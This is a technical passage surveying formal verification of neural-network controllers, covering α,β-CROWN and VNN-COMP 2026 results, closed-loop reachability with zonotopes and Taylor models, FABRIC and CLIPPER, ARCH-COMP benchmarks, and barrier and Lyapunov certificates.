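Splitting inputs works well for controllers because they have few inputs. Halving every input's interval turns one box into 8 if there are three inputs and into 64 if there are six. This is infeasible for images, since even a small one has thousands of pixels, so tools split neurons instead. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT, another leading tool, splits inputs when there are few of them and neurons when there are many.

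α,β-CROWN can split the input with the widest interval, or the one for which the interval's width times the size of its coefficient in $a^\top x + b$ is largest. Suppose the gap ranges over 40 m with a coefficient of 0.002 and the relative speed over 2 m/s with a coefficient of 0.3. The products are 0.08 and 0.6. The first rule splits the gap because 40 is the larger number, although the relative speed affects the bound far more. Li and colleagues often prefer the second rule but note that it doesn't always help.

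α,β-CROWN first tries to refute the property. It moves many random inputs step by step in the direction that lowers $F$ fastest, keeping them inside the box. If this finds no violation, the tool computes linear bounds once for the whole box. If those bounds are inconclusive, it splits the box into smaller ones, processing tens of thousands at a time on a GPU and searching each for violations as well. If it runs out of time before proving or refuting the property, it returns "unknown".

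### ACAS Xu, the historical test case

The best-known test of open-loop verifiers is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its prototype consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and motion of the two aircraft and produces one output for each of five possible advisories. It gives the advisory with the smallest output. To prove that a network never gives a certain advisory in a region of inputs, a verifier has to show that at every point in the region, at least one other output is smaller.

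*Reluplex* used these networks for its 2017 evaluation and describes them as ten times larger than any that earlier techniques could analyse. Of the ten properties to verify, four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. Ladner and colleagues report that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished.

In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 s per problem. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. α,β-CROWN typically took about 0.3 s to find a violation and two seconds or less to complete a proof. One of the hardest proofs took α,β-CROWN 12.9 s and NeuralSAT 43 s, while CORA and NNV ran out of time. Some of the progress since 2017 is due to faster hardware. Developers have also had years to tune their tools to these problems, which have been public throughout. The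 tools may therefore be slower on a new network of the same size, though probably not so slow that they would take days again.

These results concern the advisories alone and not whether the aircraft stay apart.

### The state of the art in 2026

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 problems from 24 benchmarks. Tools earn points under the scheme described in the first section. A tool's score on each benchmark is its points as a percentage of the best tool's points, and these scores are added up, so the highest possible total is 2,400. In the table, "solved" includes both proofs and valid counterexamples.

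| Tool | Score | Solved (of 3,373) | Wrong | ACAS Xu (of 186) | cersyve (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 | 186 | 12 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 | 186 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 | 186 | 11 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 | 183 | 12 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 | 177 | 5 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 | 184 | 11 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 0 | 179 | not entered |
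| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 | 118 | 6 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 | 92 | 6 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 | 178 | 9 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 | 183 | 3 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 | 157 | 6 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 | 85 | 0 |

The total score partly reflects how many benchmarks a team entered. CORA, for instance, ranks sixth even though it solved all but two of the ACAS Xu problems. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, as Kaulen and colleagues report, but the set of benchmarks has changed since then, so the two years' totals are not comparable.

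SuperSimple's results show what branch and bound contributes, because its developer deliberately left splitting out. The tool only searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds once. It solved 46% of all problems, which suggests that many are easy. On cersyve, it found all six violations but proved none of the six true properties.

That benchmark is the closest to the subject of later sections. Each cersyve network combines a controller, a model of the plant and a safety certificate, which is a function meant to show that the control loop stays safe. The verifier has to confirm that the certificate's conditions hold over the whole bounded state space of two to six dimensions, not just near a few data points. α,β-CROWN took 1.0 to 2.8 s per proof, while NeuralSAT took 87 s on the hardest one.

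Results varied much more between tools on LSNC-ReLU, which concerns the stability of a controlled quadrotor in two dimensions. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, and Vibecheck both solved all 80 problems. The next best tool solved nine, each by finding a violation. The network has only 275 parameters, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network, so an engineer cannot tell from a network's size whether a given tool will solve the problem.

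LinearizeNN shows a way to verify a camera-based controller, in this case one that steers a taxiing aircraft. A second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that stand for variations in the surroundings. The combined network therefore has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The task is to prove that the steering command stays within a given distance of a simple linear formula. The proof covers only the images that the second network can generate. Nine tools solved all 60 problems.

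Images also feature in 207 of the 208 main-track problems that the best tool, α,β-CROWN, left unanswered. The other problem concerns a power grid.

Vibecheck came second, although its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. It gave no wrong answers in the main track, but that is weaker evidence of its correctness than it may seem.

### How much a "proved" verdict is worth

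Unlike a counterexample, a "proved" verdict usually comes with nothing the user can check, so the user has to trust the software. In the long term, the organisers want to require tools to supply machine-checkable proofs as well.

The table counts wrong answers of different severity together. Most of Agate's 955 wrong answers stem from a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. An engineer would discover an invalid counterexample on the first attempt to reproduce the violation, but might never discover a false proof.

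The competition can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the answer is known beforehand. SAT ReLU has known answers, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard searches. α,β-CROWN gave its one wrong answer on SoundnessBench. On a benchmark of image-classifying transformers, ACT returned "proved" for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known violations and warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools. The results do not show whether ACT's other 77 proofs are correct.

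SobolBox samples the network, looks for the largest and smallest outputs, and reports "proved" if these satisfy the property. It is not meant to be sound. On ACAS Xu, it reported "proved" 115 times and was right each time, earning the same points as a real proof. A safety argument should not rely on such a verdict, however good the tool's record is.

Two tools can reach contradictory verdicts on the same property and both receive full points. On a new cruise-control benchmark outside the main track, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of 50 properties and refuted the other 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17. At least one property was therefore both proved and refuted, presumably because it is so close to the limit that rounding determines the result.

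Important properties are worth checking with two sound tools that use different methods. It also helps to test the set-up with a property known to be false. For example, if a simulation has produced a command of 0.7 m/s², the verifier must refute the claim that the command never exceeds 0.6 m/s².

That test also catches mistakes in the query. The competition's format, VNN-LIB, describes the violation rather than the requirement, so to prove that the command never exceeds 0.9, an engineer enters "command above 0.9" and the tool checks that no input satisfies it. If the engineer enters the requirement instead, the tool reports a harmless input as a counterexample. Another common mistake is to give the input box in the wrong units. If training rescaled all inputs to lie between −1 and 1, a box in metres describes inputs the network never receives, so a proof for that box is worthless.

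### When the answer is "unknown"

An "unknown" result can mean that the bounds are loose or that the property is almost false. Comparing the lowest value of $F$ that the counterexample search found with the verifier's lower bound helps to distinguish these cases. The true minimum lies between them. If the search reached 0.4 and the lower bound is −3, the bounds are probably loose. If the search reached 0.001, the network comes very close to violating the property, and tighter bounds may only confirm this.

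The number of undecided boxes also helps the engineer judge whether more time will help. In the two-input example, it stayed at two from round to round, so a little more time was enough. If it keeps doubling, a longer time limit rarely helps, and the engineer should change something else.

The tool's settings are the easiest thing to change. If the tool uses intervals to bound the inner neurons, switching to linear bounds gives tighter results at every later step. Optimising the slopes $\alpha$ or splitting neurons instead of inputs may also help.

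The input box may contain impossible combinations. In the cruise benchmark, the lead car starts at 32.2 m/s at most and then brakes, but a box that treats ego speed and relative speed as independent may include an ego car at 34 m/s with a lead car 2 m/s faster, at 36 m/s. α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes, but the engineer can add a linear layer before the network to compute the relative speed from the two cars' speeds. The box then bounds those two speeds, which excludes the impossible cases.

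Dividing the box into separate queries shows which parts of it are hard to verify. Four ranges for the gap and four for the ego speed give 16 queries. If 15 succeed, the engineer can concentrate on the last one, perhaps with a different limit on the command there. A slightly weaker property may also be enough. The cruise contract still works with a limit of 0.91 instead of 0.9, and even a small extra margin can save rounds of splitting.

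If none of this helps, the network's weights may be making verification hard, since two controllers that behave identically can differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. ReluSplitter, a tool that creates benchmark problems, makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it to compute exactly the same function with more neurons that switch between on and off within the box. On the benchmark that mixes such networks with their originals, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems, PyRAT solved 94 and NNV solved 57.

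## Proving safety of the closed loop over a fixed time

A bound on the network's output covers a single control period. Proving that the cruise controller keeps its distance for five seconds requires covering every possible run over 50 control periods. Reachability analysis does this by tracking sets of states instead of single runs. For each period in turn, it computes a set that contains every state the system could be in and checks that the set never contains an unsafe state.

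### The procedure

Under sample-and-hold, each control period takes four steps:

1. Enclose all states possible at the tick in a set $X_k$. At time zero, these are the starting intervals.
2. Bound the network's output over $X_k$ with linear bound propagation. This gives a set of commands $U_k$.
3. Enclose the plant's motion for every state in $X_k$ and every constant command in $U_k$. This gives a tube that contains the states at every instant of the period, and the set $X_{k+1}$ at its end.
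4. Compare the tube with the unsafe set. If they do not overlap, continue with $X_{k+1}$.

For the cruise controller's first period, suppose step 2 bounds the command between −0.5 and 0.3 m/s². After 0.1 s, the ego car's speed is then between 29.99 and 30.21 m/s and its position between 12.99 and 14.03 m. Throughout the period, the gap is at least 79 m and the required distance is at most 52.29 m, so the margin is at least 26.7 m. The other 49 periods work the same way.

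If the tube overlaps the unsafe set, the result is "unknown", because the overlapping part may contain only states the system cannot reach. Proving a reach requirement instead means checking that the whole set lies inside the goal.

### How errors grow

Each enclosure is slightly too large, and the next period starts from it, so the excess can quickly grow enough to ruin a proof. For example, suppose the plant is $x^+ = x + u$, where $x^+$ is the next state, the controller is $u = -0.5x$, and $x$ starts in $[-1, 1]$. The true next state is $0.5x$, so the true set halves in width at each step and is about $[-0.001, 0.001]$ after ten steps.

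Now suppose that a tool bounds $u$ by $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and then adds the two intervals as if $x$ and $u$ were independent, which gives $[-1.5, 1.5]$. The error comes from combinations such as $x = 1$ with $u = 0.5$, which the controller never produces. The computed set grows by a factor of 1.5 per step and reaches about ±58 after ten steps, even though the controller pulls the state towards zero.

### Zonotopes and Taylor models

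The cure is to record how $x$ and $u$ depend on each other. A zonotope does this with shared variables. It is the set of all points

$$c + \xi_1 g_1 + \dots + \xi_p g_p, \qquad -1 \le \xi_i \le 1,$$

where $c$ is the centre and the vectors $g_i$ are called generators. In the example, $x = \xi_1$ and $u = -0.5\,\xi_1$, so $x^+ = 0.5\,\xi_1$, which is exact.

For a real, nonlinear network, linear bounds might place the output within 0.05 of $-0.5x$. The zonotope then gets a new variable for the error, $x^+ = 0.5\,\xi_1 + 0.05\,\xi_2$. Each later step halves the old errors and adds a new one, so after ten steps the set is only about ±0.1. The number of generators grows with every step, so tools occasionally have to merge some of them, which slightly enlarges the set.

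Zonotopes also avoid the wrapping effect, which occurs when a tool encloses a rotated set in an axis-aligned box. If a square rotates by 45° in each step and the tool boxes the result, each new box is √2 times as wide as the last, so after ten steps the enclosure is 32 times too wide.

A Taylor model describes curved motion. It consists of a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that contains the remaining error. One of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks is a pendulum with $\ddot\theta = 2\sin\theta + 8\tau$, where $\theta$ is its angle from upright and $\tau$ the torque. With starting angle $\theta_0$ and starting speed $\omega_0$,

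$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 + \omega_0 t + (\sin\theta_0 + 4\tau)\,t^2 + R.$$

As long as the pendulum turns more slowly than 1 rad/s, the remainder $R$ is below 0.00005 rad over a control period of 0.05 s. A tool also expands $\sin\theta_0$ into a polynomial. Higher-order polynomials give smaller remainders but take more computation.

Sasaki and colleagues describe how the ARCH-COMP tools combine these sets. For both the network and the plant, CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of the variables $\xi_i$. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. CROWN-Reach inserts the network's linear bounds into the plant's Taylor models, which preserves the dependence between state and command.

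### What splitting costs

Splitting the starting set also reduces the error, because each piece allows fewer impossible combinations of state and command. For $x$ in $[0, 1]$, the command lies in $[-0.5, 0]$ and the next state in $[-0.5, 1]$, so the set no longer grows in the first step if it is split in half. But each piece still widens by a factor of 1.5 per step, so the tool needs 58 pieces to keep the whole set within ±1 after ten steps.

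Splitting again at every step works much better here. If the tool cuts the current interval into four and merges the results afterwards, the interval's width is multiplied by 0.75 at each step. Ten steps take 40 small computations and leave an interval of about ±0.06.

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables that are split. Cutting each of six variables into 58 parts gives 38 billion boxes, and even four parts per variable give 4,096. Tools therefore split only the variables that matter most. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, CROWN-Reach split four of the six that vary at the start, which gave 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove the same requirement only when the starting interval for each of the six was 100 times narrower. Covering the full starting set would take $10^{12}$ boxes of that size.

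### Working backwards

An engineer can also start from the unsafe states and compute which states lead to them. If these include no starting state, the loop is safe. One backward computation covers every starting set, whereas forward analysis has to begin again if the starting set grows.

With disturbances, a state that "leads to" a set may reach it under some disturbance or must reach it under every disturbance. For example, let $x^+ = 0.5x + \epsilon$ with $|\epsilon| \le 0.1$, and let the goal be $|x| \le 0.5$. States with $|x| \le 1.2$ may reach the goal in one step, but only those with $|x| \le 0.8$ must reach it. To prove that the loop avoids an unsafe set, a tool has to find all states that may reach that set, and it can safely include extra ones. A proof that the loop reaches its goal relies on states that must reach it, so the tool can leave some out but cannot include extra ones.

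Going backwards through a network is hard because many different states can produce the same command. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) note in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that most earlier methods for doing this handle only linear plants and that those for nonlinear plants scale poorly.

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis also works backwards, but it computes a number for each state rather than a set of states. Let $l(x)$ be the signed distance from $x$ to the unsafe set, negative inside it. If the loop is in state $x$ at time $t$, the value $V(x,t)$ is the lowest $l$ that any disturbance can cause from then until the end. This is the worst-case robustness value of the avoid requirement, and every state with $V > 0$ is safe.

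Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, apply this to a fixed controller whose measurements contain bounded errors. An open-loop verifier computes a box $U(x)$ of all commands the network might give in state $x$. The value then follows from

$$\min\{\partial_t V + H,\; l - V\} = 0, \qquad H = \min_{d,\;u \in U(x)} \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d),$$

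starting from $V = l$ at the final time $T$ and working back. Here $d$ is the disturbance and $H$ is the most unfavourable rate at which $V$ can change as the state moves. If the box $U(x)$ is too large, $V$ comes out too low, so the error is on the safe side.

The result can be much tighter because the method does not have to fit the set into a box or a zonotope. But it stores $V$ on a grid. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, six need $10^{12}$ and the quadrotor would need $10^{24}$. The grid values are also approximate, so a rigorous proof has to bound the numerical error.

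Forward analysis is usually the practical choice for a controller with many state variables. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis suits plants with few variables and oddly shaped unsafe sets. Backward analysis with sets is mainly useful for the last few steps before the goal or the unsafe set.

### Meeting in the middle: FABRIC

FABRIC, published in March 2026, computes most of the steps forward from the starting set and the remaining few backward from the goal or the unsafe set. For an avoid requirement, the forward sets must not overlap the unsafe set, and the last one must also not overlap any backward set. For a reach requirement, the last forward set must lie inside the set of states that are guaranteed to reach the goal.

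The tool uses mixed-integer programs to compute the lowest and highest values of each state variable among the states that may reach the unsafe set. It first searches the whole operating domain, which gives loose bounds. It then takes the resulting box as the new domain and repeats the computation until the box hardly shrinks. For a rigid body whose attitude the network controls, this reduced the box's volume by a factor of about 200.

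Finding the states that must reach the goal requires a different method. In the variant that performed best, the tool samples candidate states, keeps those that reach the goal, and finds the largest box that fits inside their convex hull. Sampling checks only individual states, so a forward analysis from the box has to confirm that every state in it reaches the goal.

Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC with forward analysis alone on three systems from ARCH-COMP, using controllers of three sizes. The times for the largest controllers, in seconds, were:

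| System | Forward only | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid | FABRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart on a spring | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude control | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

One forward run settles both requirements, so the fair comparison is with the last column. By that comparison, FABRIC was 3.7 times faster on the unicycle, about two times slower on attitude control and almost eight times slower on the cart. The paper's headline sevenfold speed-up compares each requirement separately with the forward run.

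On the unicycle, FABRIC replaced only three of the 50 forward steps. This suggests that the last few steps took most of the time in the forward-only run, probably because the mixed-integer program grows with every step it covers. The engineer has to choose the number of backward steps, and the paper leaves automatic selection to future work.

### Branch and bound on the whole loop

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al., September 2026) applies the method of open-loop verifiers to the closed loop. Its tool, CLIPPER, unrolls the run into one network with a copy of the controller and the plant's equations for every step. CLIPPER encloses each nonlinear term in the plant between two linear functions, much as open-loop verifiers enclose a ReLU between two lines. It can then trace linear bounds from a late step back to the starting state, which preserves the dependence between steps.

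CLIPPER first computes a box for each step. If a box fails the check, it computes tighter linear bounds for that step, and if these also fail, it splits a neuron, the starting set or the range of a state variable partway through the run. With a fixed budget of 96 pieces, allowing splits partway through made the final set 1.4 times smaller on the unicycle than splitting only the starting set, but took 25% longer. On attitude control, the final set was 1.7 times smaller and the computation took 15% longer.

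On these benchmarks, CLIPPER never split a neuron. In its first pass over the unicycle run, only seven of the controller's 500 neurons could be either on or off. Most of the looseness came from the plant, so a better network verifier alone would not have helped much.

The experiments used 12 problems from the 2025 ARCH-COMP set, converted to discrete time. CLIPPER proved six of the eight requirements that hold and computed reachable sets for the four systems whose requirement fails. No other tool handled a problem that CLIPPER did not. These are some of the times in seconds, with OvertPoly and OVERTVerify as the earlier tools based on mixed-integer programs:

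| System | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 12 | 111 | 60.4 |
| Cart on a spring (stay in bounds) | 0.7 | 562 | 984 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 3,941 | 16,348 | 13.3 |

CORA was faster on the unicycle, probably because its zonotopes can follow a set that turns with the car, whereas CLIPPER reports boxes. CORA also produced the tightest final set on six problems, compared with two for CLIPPER.

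The other tools do worse in this comparison than they usually do. The team had to modify CROWN-Reach because it has no discrete-time mode, and ran CORA's cruise-control analysis at a lower precision setting because CORA crashed at the usual one. In the 2026 competition, CORA took only 3.2 s on the continuous version of that problem, though on different hardware.

### Results of ARCH-COMP 2026

Four tools took part in 2026, with 12 benchmarks. The table gives the time in seconds for each proof. A dash means the tool reported no result.

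| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | violated |
| Cart on a spring (stay in bounds) | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 | – |
| Double pendulum (less robust controller) | 4 | unknown | 67 | 825 | – |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown | – |
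| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | – | unknown | – |

All four tools proved the cruise controller safe, although immrax did so under continuous feedback. CROWN-Reach took about 100 times as long as CORA on the quadrotor, but it proved the double-pendulum requirement that CORA could not. An engineer whose tool cannot prove a requirement should therefore try another tool before redesigning the controller.

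Sasaki and colleagues report that the verdicts are essentially the same as in 2025, on the same benchmarks and hardware. The main change was speed. JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. The controllers remain small, with at most 12 inputs and six outputs.

The docking problem has only four state variables and a simple plant, but nobody has solved it. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that rises with its distance from the target. The organisers attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement, and the tight margin probably adds to it. At the worst corner of the starting set, the speed is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so an enclosure that is 2% too wide fails. JuliaReach proved the requirement only after the range of starting speeds was halved.

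Long runs with many control periods are also hard to verify. The cart-pole controller, which balances a pole on a moving cart, acts every 0.02 s and has to meet its requirement for up to 10 s, or 500 control periods. CORA's results list this benchmark as verified, but only after shrinking each starting interval to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. A benchmark listed as verified in a results table may therefore be an easier version of the problem, so it is worth checking which starting set the proof covers.

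### How the model of time changes the verdict

The single pendulum must be within 1 rad of upright from 0.5 s onwards. Its controller meets this requirement under sample-and-hold but fails under continuous feedback, where a run from the upper corner of the starting set is still more than 1 rad from upright at 0.5 s. The controller also fails in the discrete-time version that *Closing the Loop* uses. All three results can be correct because they concern different systems.

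That discrete version updates the plant's state by the forward Euler method, $x^+ = x + f\,\Delta t$, with one step per control period. The step is 0.5 s for two of the three controllers of the cart on a spring. With steps this long, the method makes the swing of a frictionless spring grow by 12% per step, or threefold in ten steps, although the true swing is constant. This probably explains why the cart misses its goal in discrete time with these two controllers, although all four ARCH-COMP tools proved both controllers correct in continuous time.

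Engineers should choose the model of time that matches how the controller will run. If the verdict changes under a different model of time, that suggests the safety margin is very small.

### When the sets blow up

Plotting simulated runs inside the reachable sets shows whether a failed proof is due to the controller or the analysis. In the docking problem, CORA's simulated runs stay together while the computed set grows enormously, so the analysis is too loose. If the computed set fits closely around the runs and still touches the unsafe set, the controller has little margin, and a guided search near where the sets touch may find a real violation.

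When the reachable set starts to widen helps identify the cause. If it widens from the first control period, the usual remedy is to split the initial set or bound the network more tightly. If it widens suddenly later, the cause may be a sharp turn or a strongly nonlinear part of the motion, and smaller time steps, a higher Taylor order or more generators can help.

The final check can also be too coarse. In the JuliaReach simulations, the unicycle reaches its goal only at the last moment, so the reachable set for the whole last time interval was too large to fit inside the goal region. Evaluating the Taylor model at exactly 10 s gave a smaller set that fit.

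### ACAS Xu in closed loop

Open-loop verifiers can now solve all 186 standard problems about the ACAS Xu networks, but none of these problems is about whether the aircraft avoid each other. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined that question in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They made assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight.

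Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions between the aircraft. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid so that they only had to evaluate the networks at grid points, not invert them. Rounding can create collisions that would not happen with the original networks, so when the proof failed, they refined the grid until they found runs in which the aircraft also collided without rounding.

The open-loop proofs had not shown this because each property restricts the advisory for a region of inputs at a single moment. A series of advisories can lead to a collision even if each one satisfies all the properties. The previous advisory also helps determine which of the 45 networks gives the next one, and open-loop properties do not account for this switching.

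The favourable assumptions strengthen the result, because any more realistic model that also allows perfect sensors and straight flight contains the same collisions. However, the result applies to an early prototype of the networks, not to the collision-avoidance system that aircraft use.

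## Proving safety and stability without a time limit

A five-second proof for the cruise controller covers only those five seconds, and an ego car that holds its speed from the tightest start breaks the requirement soon afterwards. A longer reachability proof also covers only a fixed period. An hour's drive has 36,000 control periods, and the computed sets usually become too wide to prove the requirement long before the hour ends.

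An invariant set removes the time limit. It is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. To prove that a loop is safe forever, an engineer needs a set $S$ that meets three conditions:

- $S$ contains every starting state.
- $S$ contains no unsafe state.
- From every state in $S$, one step leads to a state in $S$.

If every state in $S$ leads to another state in $S$ after one step, a run that starts in $S$ is still there after two steps, three steps, and so on. Checking a single step from every state in $S$ therefore covers all later steps. Reachability analysis can sometimes cover them too. If all states possible after 20 steps lie within the starting set, the sets computed for those 20 steps contain every future state.

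### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

Engineers usually describe an invariant set with a function. Let $g(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$ be the state that follows $x$ in the closed loop. A barrier certificate is a function $h$ with these properties:

- $h(x) \ge 0$ for every starting state.
- $h(x) < 0$ for every unsafe state.
- If $h(x) \ge 0$, then $h(g(x)) \ge 0$.

To become unsafe, a run would have to go from a state with $h \ge 0$ to one with $h < 0$, and no step does that. Some papers use the opposite sign for $h$.

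A Lyapunov function proves stability, meaning that the state returns to an equilibrium $x^*$, such as a pendulum standing upright. On an invariant set $S$ that contains $x^*$, the function $V$ must satisfy

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne x^*, \qquad V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x),$$

where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1. $V$ behaves like stored energy. Each step removes at least a fraction $\kappa$ of it, so at most $(1-\kappa)^k$ of the original amount is left after $k$ steps. If $V$ is continuous and $S$ is bounded, the state must approach $x^*$, the only point where $V$ is zero. The region of attraction is the set of all states from which the loop converges to $x^*$, and $S$ is a part of it.

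For example, if $x^+ = 0.5x$ and $V = x^2$, the next value of $V$ is $0.25x^2$, so $V$ falls by $0.75x^2$ in each step and $\kappa = 0.75$. From $x = 1$, $V$ is below one millionth after ten steps. If the loop starts in $[-1, 1]$ and states with $|x| \ge 2$ are unsafe, $h = 1 - x^2$ is a barrier certificate, because its next value, $1 - 0.25x^2$, is never less than its current value.

The same $h$ also works for $x^+ = -x$. That loop is safe, but it alternates between two values forever, so it has no Lyapunov function.

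### One inequality over a box

If the controller and $V$ are both networks, the engineer joins them and the plant's equations into one function,

$$F(x) = V(g(x)) - (1-\kappa)\,V(x),$$

and asks an open-loop verifier to prove that $F(x) \le 0$. The condition on positive values needs no check if $V$ has a suitable form. One such form takes the difference between a network's output at $x$ and at $x^*$, squares it, and adds a small multiple of $|x - x^*|^2$. Engineers usually find the weights of $V$ by alternating between training and verification.

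The verifier α,β-CROWN checks boxes, but the invariant set is usually a curved region where $V(x) < \rho$ for some level $\rho$. Li and colleagues warn that proving $F(x) \le 0$ on a whole box $B$ is likely to fail even if the certificate is valid. They therefore check this condition for every $x$ in $B$:

$$\big(F(x) \le 0 \ \text{ and }\ g(x) \in B\big) \quad\text{or}\quad V(x) \ge \rho.$$

The condition applies only to states in the box $B$ with $V(x) < \rho$. From each of these states, $V$ must decrease and the next state must stay in $B$. These states then form an invariant set inside the region of attraction.

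For example, let $x^+ = 0.5x + 0.5x^3$, $V = x^2$ and $B = [-1.5, 1.5]$. The state grows when $|x| > 1$, so a check of the whole box fails. Setting $\rho = 0.81$ restricts the check to $|x| < 0.9$, where each step multiplies $x$ by at most 0.905. $V$ therefore falls by at least 18% per step, and the proof succeeds. The true region of attraction is $|x| < 1$. Raising $\rho$ brings the certified region closer to it but requires a smaller $\kappa$.

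### The trouble near the equilibrium

$F$ is exactly zero at the equilibrium, so the proof fails there if the bounds are even slightly loose. For example, with $x^+ = 0.5x$ and $V = x^2$ on the small box $|x| \le 0.01$, interval bounds place $V(x)$ between 0 and 0.0001 and $V(g(x))$ between 0 and 0.000025. These bounds allow $V$ to rise by up to 0.000025. Splitting the box shrinks this number, but it stays positive for every box that contains zero.

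The usual remedy is a tolerance $\varepsilon$, so that the verifier only has to prove $F(x) < \varepsilon$. In a code example, Li and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, which gives

$$V(g(x)) < 0.9\,V(x) + 10^{-6}.$$

Under this condition, $V$ keeps falling until it is close to $\varepsilon/\kappa = 10^{-5}$ or below. For $V = x^2$, this level corresponds to $|x|$ of about 0.003. The proof does not show what happens below this level, where the loop might oscillate slightly or settle at a different point. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ must also be at most $\kappa\rho$, or the region where $V < \rho$ may not be invariant.

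A condition with a tolerance but no $\kappa$ term proves almost nothing about the long run. For example, $V(g(x)) - V(x) < 10^{-6}$ allows $V$ to rise by almost a millionth at each step, or almost 1 over a million steps. Li and colleagues use this simplified inequality to introduce the idea, so a reader who copies it instead of the version in the code gets a much weaker result.

Another remedy is to exclude from the proof a small region around the equilibrium where $V$ is at most $c_1$. In continuous time, the engineer proves that $V$ falls wherever it lies between $c_1$ and a higher level $c_2$, and that the motion never points out of the box. Every run that starts below $c_2$ then enters the small region and cannot leave it, because $V$ would have to rise through states where it falls. In discrete time, a run could jump out of the region in a single step, so a separate check is needed to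 rule this out.

The arithmetic for a disturbance is the same as for a tolerance. Let $x^+ = 0.5x + w$ with $|w| \le 0.1$, and let $V = x^2$. Since $(0.5x + w)^2 \le 0.5x^2 + 2w^2$, the next value of $V$ is at most $0.5V + 0.02$. Runs therefore approach the region where $V \le 0.02/0.5 = 0.04$, or $|x| \le 0.2$, and stay there once inside. No smaller bound is possible, because a constant disturbance of 0.1 holds the state at 0.2.

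### Three ways to check the inequality

Sum-of-squares programming proves that an expression is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares. In the first example, $V(x) - V(g(x)) = 0.75x^2$ is already a square. For larger problems, an optimiser searches for a suitable sum, and the result covers all states without splitting. The plant, controller and certificate generally have to be polynomials, which excludes ReLU and tanh networks. The engineer also has to choose which polynomial terms to allow.

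SMT solvers such as dReal accept many kinds of nonlinear functions, but the time they need rises steeply with the size of the network.

Linear bound propagation with splitting works as it does for a network alone, except that the bounds enclose the whole expression, including the plant and the certificate. Checking the condition at randomly sampled states takes less computation but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

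Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, compared linear bounds with dReal. They worked in continuous time, where the barrier condition involves the gradient of $h$:

$$\max_{u \in U}\ \nabla h(x) \cdot \dot{x}(x, u) \ \ge\ -\alpha\, h(x) \quad \text{wherever } h(x) \ge 0.$$

Inside the safe region, $h$ may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. $U$ is the set of commands the actuators can carry out. If the plant's equations are linear in $u$, the maximum lies at a corner of $U$, so the verifier only has to examine a few commands.

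The gradient of a network is a product of matrices, one per layer, so bounding it requires bounding products. If $a \ge a_l$ and $b \ge b_l$, then $(a - a_l)(b - b_l) \ge 0$, which gives the linear bound $ab \ge a_l b + b_l a - a_l b_l$. The team combined such bounds with linear approximations of the plant that include the approximation error. They divided the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and split each undecided simplex along its longest edge.

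All six certificates passed. Each row of the table is a different benchmark, and times are in seconds:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Linear bounds | Regions examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 | 1,432 | 635 |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 | 3,554 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 | 25,446 | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 144.7 | 9,142 | timeout |
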